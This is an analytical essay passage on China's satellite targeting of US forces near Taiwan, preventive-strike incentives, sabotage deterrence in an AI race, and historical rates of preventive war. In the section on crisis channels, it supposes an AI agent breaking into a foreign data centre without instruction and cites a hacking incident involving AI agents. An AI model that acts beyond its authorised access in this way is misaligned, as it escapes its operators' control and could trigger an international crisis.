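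The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, says the United States still has more satellites than China. The United States may not have more of the satellites used to watch ships, however. In 2022 the Pentagon estimated that China owned about half of the world's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) satellites, which would mean the United States had no more of them than China did.

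Experts also disagree about how good China's sensors are. Gagnon called China's remote-sensing network the "second-best" in the world. Kong (2026) reports in *China leads in GPS-style, reconnaissance and anti-satellite abilities* that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, put China ahead of the United States in reconnaissance. Gagnon's judgement is probably more reliable, because he has access to secret information and had no reason to understate China's abilities when arguing that the United States needs weapons to attack satellites.

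The number of satellites alone does not show how well a country can track ships, because large satellites cover far more area than small ones. A satellite also helps only if it passes over the right stretch of sea, can see through the weather, and gets its picture to someone who can use it before the ship has moved on.

China has a particular advantage in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays over the same part of the Earth. In August 2023 it launched the first radar satellite to work from there, and no other country had one by May 2024, according to Defense One's *Chinese satellites are breaking the US 'monopoly' on long-range targeting*. China says the satellite serves civilian purposes such as agriculture, but Gagnon replied that it looks at the ocean. In December 2023 China added Yaogan-41, an optical satellite in the same kind of orbit. The Commission thinks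 Yaogan-41 can probably follow car-sized objects across the Pacific and Indian Oceans, although its camera needs light and clear skies.

The United States and its allies watch the region with a wider mix of sensors. The Strategist's *Another lesson from Ukraine for Taiwan's friends* (2025) lists long-range radars in Japan and Australia, patrol aircraft, large drones, undersea sensors and hundreds of military and commercial satellites. But they can no longer count on being able to fly the aircraft close to China. Zachary Burdette's *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (2025) notes that the United States had 24 times as many fourth-generation fighters as China in 2004 and only 1.5 times as many in 2024. American forces depend more on satellites as their aircraft lose access to the area.

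The United States is still ahead under water. Burdette expects American submarines to hunt in the Taiwan Strait itself, finding ships with their own sonar and periscopes and sinking them with torpedoes. Satellites can do little to find a submarine that stays deep and slow. In 2023, Chinese naval researchers published a study of weaknesses in American undersea surveillance, so China is at least looking for ways to defeat it.

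Geography also makes different targets easy for each side to find. A Chinese invasion fleet would have to load at well-known ports, cross the strait and unload at one of about a dozen suitable beaches. Each transport would probably spend at least 12 hours in port between crossings. American forces would therefore know where to point their sensors. American ships would be harder to find because they could approach from anywhere in a vast stretch of ocean, but China has known the locations of American air bases for decades.

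### From a radio signal to a missile strike

To hit an aircraft carrier at sea, China has to complete several steps before the carrier gets away.

| Step | How China could do it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rough area | Several satellites pick up the ship's radar or radio and compare when the signal reached each of them | The ship stays silent, or a decoy transmits elsewhere |
| Find the exact position | A radar or optical satellite photographs the area | No satellite is overhead, cloud blocks a camera, or jamming spoils a radar image |
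| Identify the ship | Analysts or software tell the carrier from tankers and decoys | A false match |
| Fire | A headquarters sends the position to a missile unit | Slow decisions or broken communications |
| Hit | The missile's own sensor finds the ship | The ship has moved too far, or defences stop the missile |

Burdette cites an estimate that China's listening satellites can locate a ship to within tens of kilometres. If the error is 30 km, the ship could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres of sea. That is far too imprecise for aiming a missile, but it narrows the area an imaging satellite has to search.

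A carrier moving at 30 knots can travel 56 km in an hour, so if an hour passes between a picture of the carrier and the missile's arrival, the ship may be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres. If China cuts the delay to 20 minutes, the circle shrinks to a ninth of that size, and the missile's sensor has a much better chance of finding the ship. China could also send the missile corrections in flight if a satellite kept the carrier in view.

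Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, far enough to hit Guam, according to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual report of the Department of War (formerly Defense). Some scholars predicted in 2016 that China's effective reach would stay within 400 to 600 km of its coast because an enemy could destroy the satellites China needed to aim farther. Burdette thinks they were wrong because large groups of satellites are hard to destroy. But a missile's range doesn't show that China can complete every step from finding to hitting a moving ship whose crew is trying to evade attack, and China has never done so in war.

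Air bases are much easier targets, and China needs satellites mainly to learn when the aircraft are there. The Strategist illustrates the value of that knowledge with two Ukrainian drone strikes within three days in December 2025, which hit Russian fighters in Crimea that were armed, fuelled and about to take off. It infers that Ukraine knew when the jets were getting ready, probably with help from allied surveillance.

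American missile batteries on trucks fall between ships and bases. The US Army and Marine Corps have created units that would fire at Chinese ships from land. In 2013, RAND's *Employing Land-Based Anti-Ship Missiles in the Western Pacific* described such weapons as mobile and relatively easy to conceal. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) leaves open whether the units would survive and argues that they may need ways to counter Chinese sensors. The Commission finds that American forces are having more trouble staying undetected even as they spread out.

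No public evidence shows how many of these launchers China could find. China would face the same difficulties the United States faces in looking for Chinese launchers. In 1991, American forces had no confirmed kills of Iraq's Scud launchers. However, a small island has few roads for a launcher to use, and the ships and aircraft that bring it missiles may reveal its location.

### What AI has been shown to do

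In April 2026 Chinese aerospace researchers presented a program called the Air Target Agent System. According to Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, a large language model breaks a request into smaller tasks, chooses an image-analysis program for each, and tries another approach if one fails, all without human intervention. The researchers say this makes analysis faster. One of them, Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the team would explore larger-scale, real applications in the future. The system is therefore a research demonstration, and nothing published connects it to a missile unit.

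In February 2026, shortly before the attack on Iran, a Chinese company called MizarVision drew attention when its labelled satellite images of the American build-up in the Middle East spread on social media. Trevithick and Altman see this as a sign of how much commercial imagery is now available to the Chinese government. The images are limited evidence about a war in the Pacific, because much of a build-up happens at known bases and ports, where it is easier to find than a carrier that is trying to hide. The labels also don't show how much of the analysis was automated or how long it took. Iran's leaders could have seen such images too, but they still met above ground on 28 February.

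SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the Pentagon's annual report put new emphasis on China's use of satellites and AI to track American forces and improve its strikes. This is evidence of what China is trying to build, but it doesn't show how well the software performs.

The United States has more experience with such software. Project Maven began in 2017, and military exercises since then have shown that automatic detection can make choosing targets much faster. Yet Shelby Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the US agency responsible for satellite imagery, says its analysts still do much of their work by eye. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, blames secrecy rules that keep good training images from developers, slow purchasing, and analysts' preference for checking everything themselves because they are personally accountable for their judgements.

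She also explains why software that is good at detection may not be ready for targeting. Knowing that an object is a tank is enough for many purposes, but an attack may require knowing which model it is, and the enemy can change its equipment or camouflage faster than developers can gather new examples. At sea, software may find every large ship in an image but be unable to tell which one is the carrier.

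Pierson warns that if the United States is slow to adopt AI, China could detect American movements across a whole theatre in near-real time while American leaders wait for analysts. Her paper, which reflects information up to January 2026, bases its account of China's progress on a 2019 study of Chinese AI strategy and the Commission's 2025 report. Kong mentions reports that the United States later used large AI models at every stage of targeting in the Iran war, though the details are secret. Both accounts could be right if the American military uses AI heavily in one campaign while routine analysis elsewhere remains slow. Neither shows which country could get a ship's position to a missile crew sooner.

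### Why China might strike American forces first

China could have two different windows for an early strike, one of which would last for days. At the start of a crisis, American fighters would be parked at a few large bases in Japan and Guam, some ships would be in port, and many missile batteries would be in their barracks. Within a week or so, the aircraft could scatter to smaller airfields and the ships could put to sea, and China would know much less about where to aim than it did on the first day.

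The other window would last for years. China might think it can see American forces well now, but expect to lose this advantage as the United States buys decoys, drones and small satellites. Only this longer window could give China a preventive motive to go to war. The shorter window matters once China has decided to invade, or thinks a crisis is about to become a war.

Even then, attacking American forces has a large drawback, because it would guarantee that the United States fought when it might have stayed out. Suppose that an invasion has an 80% chance of success if the United States stays out, and 40% if it joins in after dispersing its forces. If China instead opens the war with a surprise attack on American ships and bases, its chance of success is 50%. The attack then looks better to China only if it thinks the United States is more than 75% likely to intervene anyway. The table shows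 how this threshold changes.

| Situation | Chance of success if China strikes first | American intervention must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| American forces have partly dispersed | 45% | 87.5% |
| Starting case | 50% | 75% |
| Better sensors help China only in the opening attack | 60% | 50% |
| Better sensors help China throughout the war | 60% | 67% |

In the last row, better sensors also raise China's chance against dispersed American forces from 40% to 50%. The threshold is higher than in the row above because China loses less by waiting. China is therefore less tempted to strike first if it can find American ships throughout a war than if it can find them only on the opening day, even though the lasting ability is worse for the United States overall.

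These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the damage from a war with the United States and the risk that it would become nuclear. They also leave out Japan, whose territory China would be hitting if it fired missiles at the American bases there. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could be a "survival threatening situation", the term in Japanese law for a situation that can justify military action. A strike on the bases would make Japanese intervention almost certain, so China would have to be very sure that the United States was going to intervene before launching one.

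### Why the United States might hurry

American commanders know that their ships and aircraft are easiest to hit in port or on the ground, so their obvious response is to move them. They might also consider attacking missiles and radars on the Chinese mainland, or Chinese satellites, which Gagnon says the United States must be able to attack.

The United States has little to gain by firing the first shot. It wants to keep Taiwan out of Chinese hands, and it already has that as long as China does not attack. Burdette argues that American forces should concentrate on China's troop transports and the ports that serve them, because an invasion fails if too few soldiers and supplies get across. An early strike would come before the transports load and sail, which is when they become vulnerable. He advises against hunting China's mobile missile launchers, since China has hundreds and can hide them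 in cities and forests. An early American strike could therefore do little to protect American bases from missiles.

The greater danger is that China would misread American precautions. If three carriers left port on the same day, Chinese officers might think the United States was preparing to attack, or that their best targets were escaping. Better satellites would let China notice the departures sooner. Hersman and colleagues describe the same danger of misreading with nuclear weapons.

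The United States can reduce this danger by spreading out its forces before any crisis. Under its Army Ready Forward programme, the US Army already rotates troops, equipment and supplies through the region, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). If American units are always on the move, another movement is less likely to alarm China, and fewer units will be in barracks on the first day of a war.

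### Hiding, decoys and spare satellites

A ship can avoid listening satellites by switching off its radar and radios, but then its crew must rely on other ships or aircraft to warn them of an attack. Dispersal also has a drawback, because aircraft spread over eight airfields need fuel, weapons and mechanics at all eight. Burdette lists shelters, quick runway repair, missile defences and drones that don't need runways as other ways to keep fighting from bases that China can see.

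He thinks decoys may be more useful than weapons that destroy Chinese satellites. Suppose a battery has four real launchers and twelve decoys, and China can't tell them apart. If China can fire only four missiles and each destroys what it hits, it will destroy one real launcher on average. To be sure of destroying all four, it needs sixteen. But the decoys must be convincing in every way that China can check. If Chinese satellites are listening for radio signals, a decoy that never sends one will not fool China for long.

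Both countries also have to consider the possible loss of their satellites. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Warned of Risks from China's Growing Space Capabilities* (2025) reports that China has invested in ways to blind American forces at the start of a war. Many American officials fear a "space Pearl Harbor" that would leave their forces unable to see or communicate.

Burdette thinks these fears are exaggerated. He separates two questions that people often confuse: how much American forces depend on satellites, and how well the satellite networks would work after losing some satellites. American forces depend heavily on satellites to find moving targets on the Chinese mainland, but much less to fight aircraft or to find an invasion fleet close to Taiwan, which submarines, drones and Taiwanese observers can also see. He concludes that China could probably "degrade but not deny" American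 access to space. Even if China destroyed half of the American imaging satellites, the rest would still pass over regularly. The United States might run out of long-range missiles before it ran out of targets it could find.

His optimism assumes that the United States keeps paying for small satellites and for alternatives to them. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* similarly recommends large numbers of cheap drones and small satellites that can survive losses. The Strategist is more pessimistic, arguing that China has some conceivable way to defeat every allied sensor, from attacking radars to shooting down patrol aircraft, and that bad weather could hide Chinese movements at a critical moment. But China would have to defeat most of these sensors at about the same time and keep them from recovering for weeks.

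Burdette's argument that large satellite networks are hard to destroy also applies to China's network, which is unwelcome for the United States. He expects China's ability to find and hit distant American forces to be a serious and lasting problem. This weakens the case that China must strike before it loses its advantage, because a country that expects to keep an advantage has no need to use it soon. China's growing reliance on its own satellites may also make it more cautious about starting a fight in space.

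A mistaken belief could still cause an attack. Burdette notes that Chinese officers have reportedly become less optimistic about what attacks on satellites could achieve, but some may still think that a country that loses its satellites can be beaten quickly. The United States could therefore make war less likely by showing in exercises that its forces can fight with fewer satellites. This would not require revealing where its ships would be in a war.

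### Whether China is running out of time

The best-known claim about timing comes from Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific. In March 2021 he told Congress that China might threaten Taiwan within six years, and the period up to 2027 became known as the "Davidson window". General Ronald Clark, who helped prepare that testimony and now commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that he was still working towards 2027. He meant 2027 as a deadline for American readiness, not a forecast of war.

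Officials discussing China's plans also confuse readiness with intention, although an army can aim to be ready by a certain date without its leaders intending to use it then. According to the Department of War's 2025 report, China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. But American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

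There are some reasons to doubt the March assessment. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) points out that the public version did not explain its reasoning and appeared as President Trump was taking a friendlier tone towards China. Analysts told the American broadcaster KEYT that the assessment would not much change how the three governments prepare for war.

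In October, The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed current and former officials and others, reported that American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, and gave more detailed reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and left only Xi and one other active member on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. China also wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election, since some Chinese officials hoped for a government more open to unification. One American official said that too much was not yet in place for what would probably be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings.

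The reported reasons concern the state of China's army, the difficulty of an invasion and the chance of getting Taiwan without one, not whether China can find American ships. The agencies also judged that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervenes, and that a long war could do unprecedented economic damage to both countries. Better satellites might slightly reduce the military risk, but they would not reduce the economic risk.

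The wider balance doesn't clearly give China a reason to hurry either. Some changes will make an invasion harder. *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Taiwan's parliament approved NT$240 billion (about US$7.3 billion) that month for drones and other unmanned systems over six years. Other changes favour China. It now spends more than the United States on military equipment, according to a Washington consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about US$14 billion since May, calling it a "negotiating chip". China's army may also recover from the purges. A rising state usually does better by waiting, and China is still rising in most of these respects.

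The political window seems the most likely to close. The officials who spoke to Reuters thought China might look more to force from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth consecutive term, particularly under President Lai Ching-te. Chinese leaders might then conclude that peaceful unification was slipping away. That would give them a kind of preventive motive, but they would have it even without satellites.

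Sensors would have more effect on how such a war began. China has reportedly concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must succeed quickly. If its leaders decided to invade and were almost certain the United States would fight, they would have good reason to hit American bases in the first hours, before the aircraft there could scatter. If they thought the United States might stay out, they would do better to leave those bases alone, even if Chinese sensors could see them clearly.

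## The race for advanced AI: attacking before a rival's lead becomes permanent

A government might also go to war over a lead that its rival does not have yet. Suppose Chinese leaders believed that an American company was a year away from building AI that could find every Chinese missile launcher, read every coded order and keep improving faster than China could adapt. China's forces would still be as safe as before, but its leaders might consider attacking the data centres training the AI, much as Israel bombed Iraq's reactor before Iraq had a bomb.

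A state can often regain a lost intelligence lead, but people who fear a rival's AI expect a fast and permanent change.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out what might lead a government to launch such an attack. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It leaves aside the technical questions and covers the political consequences if rapid progress continued. Its framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* from the RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

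They begin with the expected shift in the balance of power. Leaders have most to fear if they think AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to get it will keep those gains. If AI instead spreads slowly through factories and armies, a country that lags has time to catch up.

Leaders must also ask whether force could stop the shift, and experts disagree about the basic facts. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the computers used for AI as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets, and that neither China nor the United States could do this on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Even a successful attack might only delay the rival, since most of its researchers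 would still know how to start again.

The third variable is what a state could lose by attacking, which between nuclear powers includes the risk of nuclear war. The fourth is how likely leaders think a conflict is even if they don't attack. Conflict here means open war or demands a rival might make once it is stronger, so this variable is a version of the commitment problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how the four factors fit together. Suppose a state thinks its rival has an 80% chance of gaining dominance through AI, and that a dominant rival would be 75% likely to crush it, a loss of 100. Attacking would halve the rival's chance of dominance but bring an expected loss of 20, perhaps from a 20% risk of a nuclear war as bad as being crushed.

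| Case | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 50 | Attack |
| The rival's chance of dominance is only 40% | 30 | 35 | Wait |
| An attack cuts that chance by a quarter, not a half | 60 | 65 | Wait |
| An attack costs 40 | 60 | 70 | Wait |
| A dominant rival is only 40% likely to crush the state | 32 | 36 | Wait |

The state attacks in the starting case, but changing any one of the four variables is enough to make it wait. Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and the number of conditions that must hold at once is a good reason to believe them.

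They also conclude that a country is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A country that already has AGI has seen what it can do, and might use it to make an attack easier and more effective. A country without AGI has more to fear, but it would have to risk nuclear war over a forecast to prevent a rival's monopoly. If this is right, the danger would continue after one country won the race, and the loser might even expect an attack and try to strike first.

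The incentive to attack depends largely on what leaders believe AGI would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to have it would gain an advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Clark sees a dilemma, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack.

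At present this belief seems weaker in China, which would have more reason to act on it. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. That scepticism makes an early attack less likely, but if it proved wrong, Chinese leaders might suddenly change their minds and think they had very little time.

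### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attacks on AI projects to keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly degrading the training of a model and go as far as destroying data centres. Because each country would expect this, none would make the attempt. The three men think this deterrence already exists among the great powers, and they want to make it more stable.

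Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the country in the lead:

- China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely, in his estimate).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage would work as its supporters expect. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which could lead to the war the policy is meant to prevent. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds the policy attractive needs some estimate of both outcomes.

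A deterrent threat works best when the other side knows what it must not do. Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a government can hardly convey such a threat if it cannot picture the future AI it wants to prevent, or name reliable signs that a rival is close to building it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues fear that each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

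Delaney replies that vague limits can deter too. NATO countries have not said exactly which Russian flights they would shoot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never fire. China could also start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. This is a fair answer as long as mistakes do little harm and there is time to correct them, as when a pilot who has flown too far can turn back. But a government that thought its rival's AI was improving itself daily might not want to begin with small steps.

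Lonergan also objects that developing a technology differs from adopting it. An army has to fit new AI into its weapons, plans and training before it can fight better, so an attack on a laboratory might come long before the AI posed a military threat. She thinks governments would find it easier to deter particular uses of AI than its development. Great powers have had some success in deterring specific cyberattacks, but very little in stopping one another from building the means to carry them out. But she accepts that threats to a rival's power supplies, data centres and access to chips could influence its choices.

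Fearon questions whether a lead in AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. His chapter on AI and nuclear deterrence appears in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. China would then keep its second-strike force, and the United States could not simply dictate to it. Delaney largely agrees, and thinks that even an ingenious disarming attack might leave dozens of warheads. His 70% estimate for the first step therefore looks rather high, unless Chinese leaders greatly underestimate their own forces.

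Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States fighting a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still do not rule out such a war. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if a rival were visibly going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace.

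They also point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island. Such a war is probably the most plausible setting for an attack on an AI programme, because a government already at war has accepted much of the harm that would otherwise deter it, and it might also bomb data centres for ordinary military reasons.

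These arguments also count against racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing claim, rivals that want to survive will see this too, so the race makes war between great powers more likely.

### How long an AI lead lasts

Delaney argues that the size of the gap between two countries' AI is what matters, not which country reaches superintelligence first. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its power. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, but with slower progress, a large lead might never develop.

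The gap is hard to measure from outside. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Laboratories may also keep their strongest models to themselves, so the real gap could be longer or shorter than it looks.

China has less computing power than the United States, which limits what it could gain by stealing AI models. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any AI lead short-lived, but a country that stole the best model would still need the computing power to run it. Delaney warns that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States.

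A short lag would also matter more if AI sped up research. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast of "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At ten times today's pace, a country three months behind would be missing progress that now takes two and a half years.

Finding a rival's missiles depends on satellites and past images as well as AI models, so a three-month lag in models doesn't mean a three-month lag in finding missiles. Public AI benchmarks don't measure a country's satellites or image archives. Suppose two countries have the same AI, but one has a hundred radar satellites and ten years of secret images of its rival's bases, while the other has ten satellites and one year of images. The first country will be much better at finding launchers. The second can't close the gap with a better model alone, because it also has to build and launch satellites and wait while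 they collect images.

The country with the better model may be slower to use it. Pierson reports that American image analysts still do much of their work by eye, which shows how an agency can fall behind its own country's technology. Mazarr expects many benefits of advanced AI to take years to arrive, because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture things.

Hacking is the main exception, because an intelligence agency can use a model that finds flaws in a rival's software without waiting for new satellites or factories. Israel's access to Tehran's cameras showed how much an agency can learn once it has broken into a rival's systems. But the rival can repair its software when it discovers the intrusion, so this advantage is more likely to be temporary than permanent.

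A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to become permanent unless AI greatly speeds up research. If China were three months behind, the United States would not have time to build the sensors and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, although China's shortage of computing power could make the lag longer. A short lag would also weaken China's motive for sabotage, because a country only three months behind has little need to start a war to catch up. Still, a six-month delay, the least that Delaney counts as success, might put China ahead.

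### Ways to lower the pressure

In the example above, the state stops preferring an attack once it thinks a dominant rival would be less than 50% likely to crush it, so the rival doesn't have to win its complete trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about the United States. It proposes that the United States show it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. Modest reassurance might be enough, because US adversaries are unsure whether such dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, and what it would do with it. The reassurance might also only have to last until the adversaries caught up.

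Even so, such promises are hard to believe. Patell and Guest explain that a penalty that seems large today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. A later president might also want different things, or power might change what the current one wants. Public promises are especially weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one to China if the United States gained from it. Promises by the government alone would not be enough either, because Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power and would probably expect a promise to cover companies too.

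A stronger kind of assurance would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush a rival. Delaney considers rules requiring American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build AI without this safeguard. This would reassure China only if Chinese inspectors could check that the most secret American military systems followed the rules. The United States would also have to accept a limit it could not remove in an emergency, and Delaney doubts it would.

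RAND's "Rideout" strategy depends less on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Resilience makes an attack less useful. In the example, attacking is no longer worthwhile if it would cut the rival's chance of dominance by less than a third. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single site is vital.

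Riding out an attack would require countermeasures that keep up with fast-changing weapons, and enough time to build the defences. A rival that saw data centres moving underground might decide it had to attack before the work was finished, much as a state might strike missiles before they disperse. The strategy also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, because the United States can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them open to attack. Delaney notes that people who favour sabotage should want data centres in remote places, with security good enough to keep out most intruders but not a determined foreign government.

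Mazarr prefers protection. He argues that nuclear deterrence in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike, whereas sabotage deterrence requires both sides to remain vulnerable to one. He would combine resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Strong defences would make these promises easier to believe, because each country would gain less by attacking.

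American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, six months before Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons.

A direct channel for dealing with AI incidents would be most useful after an accident. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American agent broke into a Chinese data centre without being told to, China might think a sabotage campaign had begun. To correct the mistake, American officials would have to find out quickly what had happened, be free to share technical evidence, and reach someone in Beijing with the authority to delay a response. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. That may be difficult, since Lonergan says they have struggled to agree even on what human control of AI-enabled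 weapons means.

A lasting agreement would need inspections or other verification, because a phone line cannot show that a rival isn't secretly racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, suggests that verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one country could break out. This is plausible, because inspectors who see that a rival is about to succeed could tell their government that its last chance to attack has come. An agreement would have to stop both countries well short of that point.

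A shared fear of losing control of AI might help them agree to this, although models differ on whether it would. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the possible catastrophe has no effect on whether a country races. Roughly, a country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the catastrophe whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Talks could lead to cooperation only if each government were convinced that the other would stop if it did.

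## How often closing windows have led to war

Israel attacked Hezbollah and Iran while it could still find their leaders, but it is the exception among the seven cases. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Soviet war scare of the early 1980s passed without an attack, and the rivalries over Korea, China's nuclear forces, Taiwan and advanced AI have not led to one so far. These cases stand out because one side had much better intelligence than the other, or might soon have it, so they are a poor guide to how often closing windows lead to war. A list of wars compiled without looking for intelligence leads is a better guide.

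Historians have long called some wars preventive, but scholars began to discuss windows as a cause of war only in the 1980s, according to Van Evera's *Causes of War*. Lebow published *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* in 1984. Later answers range from "almost never" to about a third of all wars, partly because scholars have counted different things.

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted preemptive wars. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) counted both kinds together. Lebow recorded the motives of states that started wars, and Van Evera listed major wars he thought windows had helped cause.

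| Study | Wars examined | What the author counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter | 67 wars since 1815 | Preemptive wars | 3 (about 4%) |
| Lindley | 79 wars between states, 1816–1997 | Preemptive or preventive wars | 15 to 26 (19 to 33%), with a best estimate of 23 (29%) |
| Lebow | 94 wars since 1648 involving a rising, great or dominant power | Motives for starting a war | Standing 58% of motives, security 18% |
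| Van Evera | Major wars since 1756 | Wars arguably due to real or imagined windows | 9 |

### How the authors reached their numbers

Reiter's three wars are the First World War, the fighting between China and the United States in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Van Evera accepts the first and third, but he treats China's attack in 1950 as opportunistic. He adds Hitler's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940, and probably the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Both men include the First World War, but Reiter thinks Germany mobilised preemptively in 1914 and Van Evera thinks Russia did. Van Evera also objects to the phrase "almost never" for something that helped to cause three major wars in 180 years, which is reasonable given that one of them was the First World War.

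Lindley used existing databases, rather than his own judgment, to identify which state attacked first in each war and which states wanted to overturn the status quo. In 15 wars, a satisfied state attacked a dissatisfied one, and he assumed that it acted out of fear. In 53 others, a dissatisfied state attacked a satisfied one, which he classed as aggression. The remaining 11 cases were unclear because both sides were satisfied or both were dissatisfied.

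To sort the 11 unclear attackers, he compared the attackers' strength. The satisfied attackers had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power, and the aggressors had 70%. Adding the 11 to the satisfied group raised its average only to 48%, so he inferred that about eight of them had also acted out of fear. This gave him his best estimate of 23 wars.

The inference depends on frightened states usually attacking when they are weak. Levy argues that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, because they have little chance of winning. A dominant state that attacks because it expects to decline would look like an aggressor in Lindley's comparison. His minimum of 19% is therefore easier to defend than his best estimate, although it also includes some odd cases. For example, the Vietnam War counts as preemptive or preventive because the database lists the United States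 as the first to attack and North Vietnam as the dissatisfied side. The databases also don't record whether an attack was imminent, so Lindley cannot separate preemption from prevention.

Lebow put both kinds of war under "security", along with wars to protect territory, independence or a regime. Preventive wars must therefore make up only part of his 18% for security. He thinks states have fought far more often for standing, their rank among other states. The distinction is hard to apply to a declining power, which may fear for both its safety and its rank. Lebow gave the two motives equal weight for Germany and Austria in 1914, although he believes standing mattered more. Security was more common in his later cases, contributing to 10 of 31 wars in the twentieth century.

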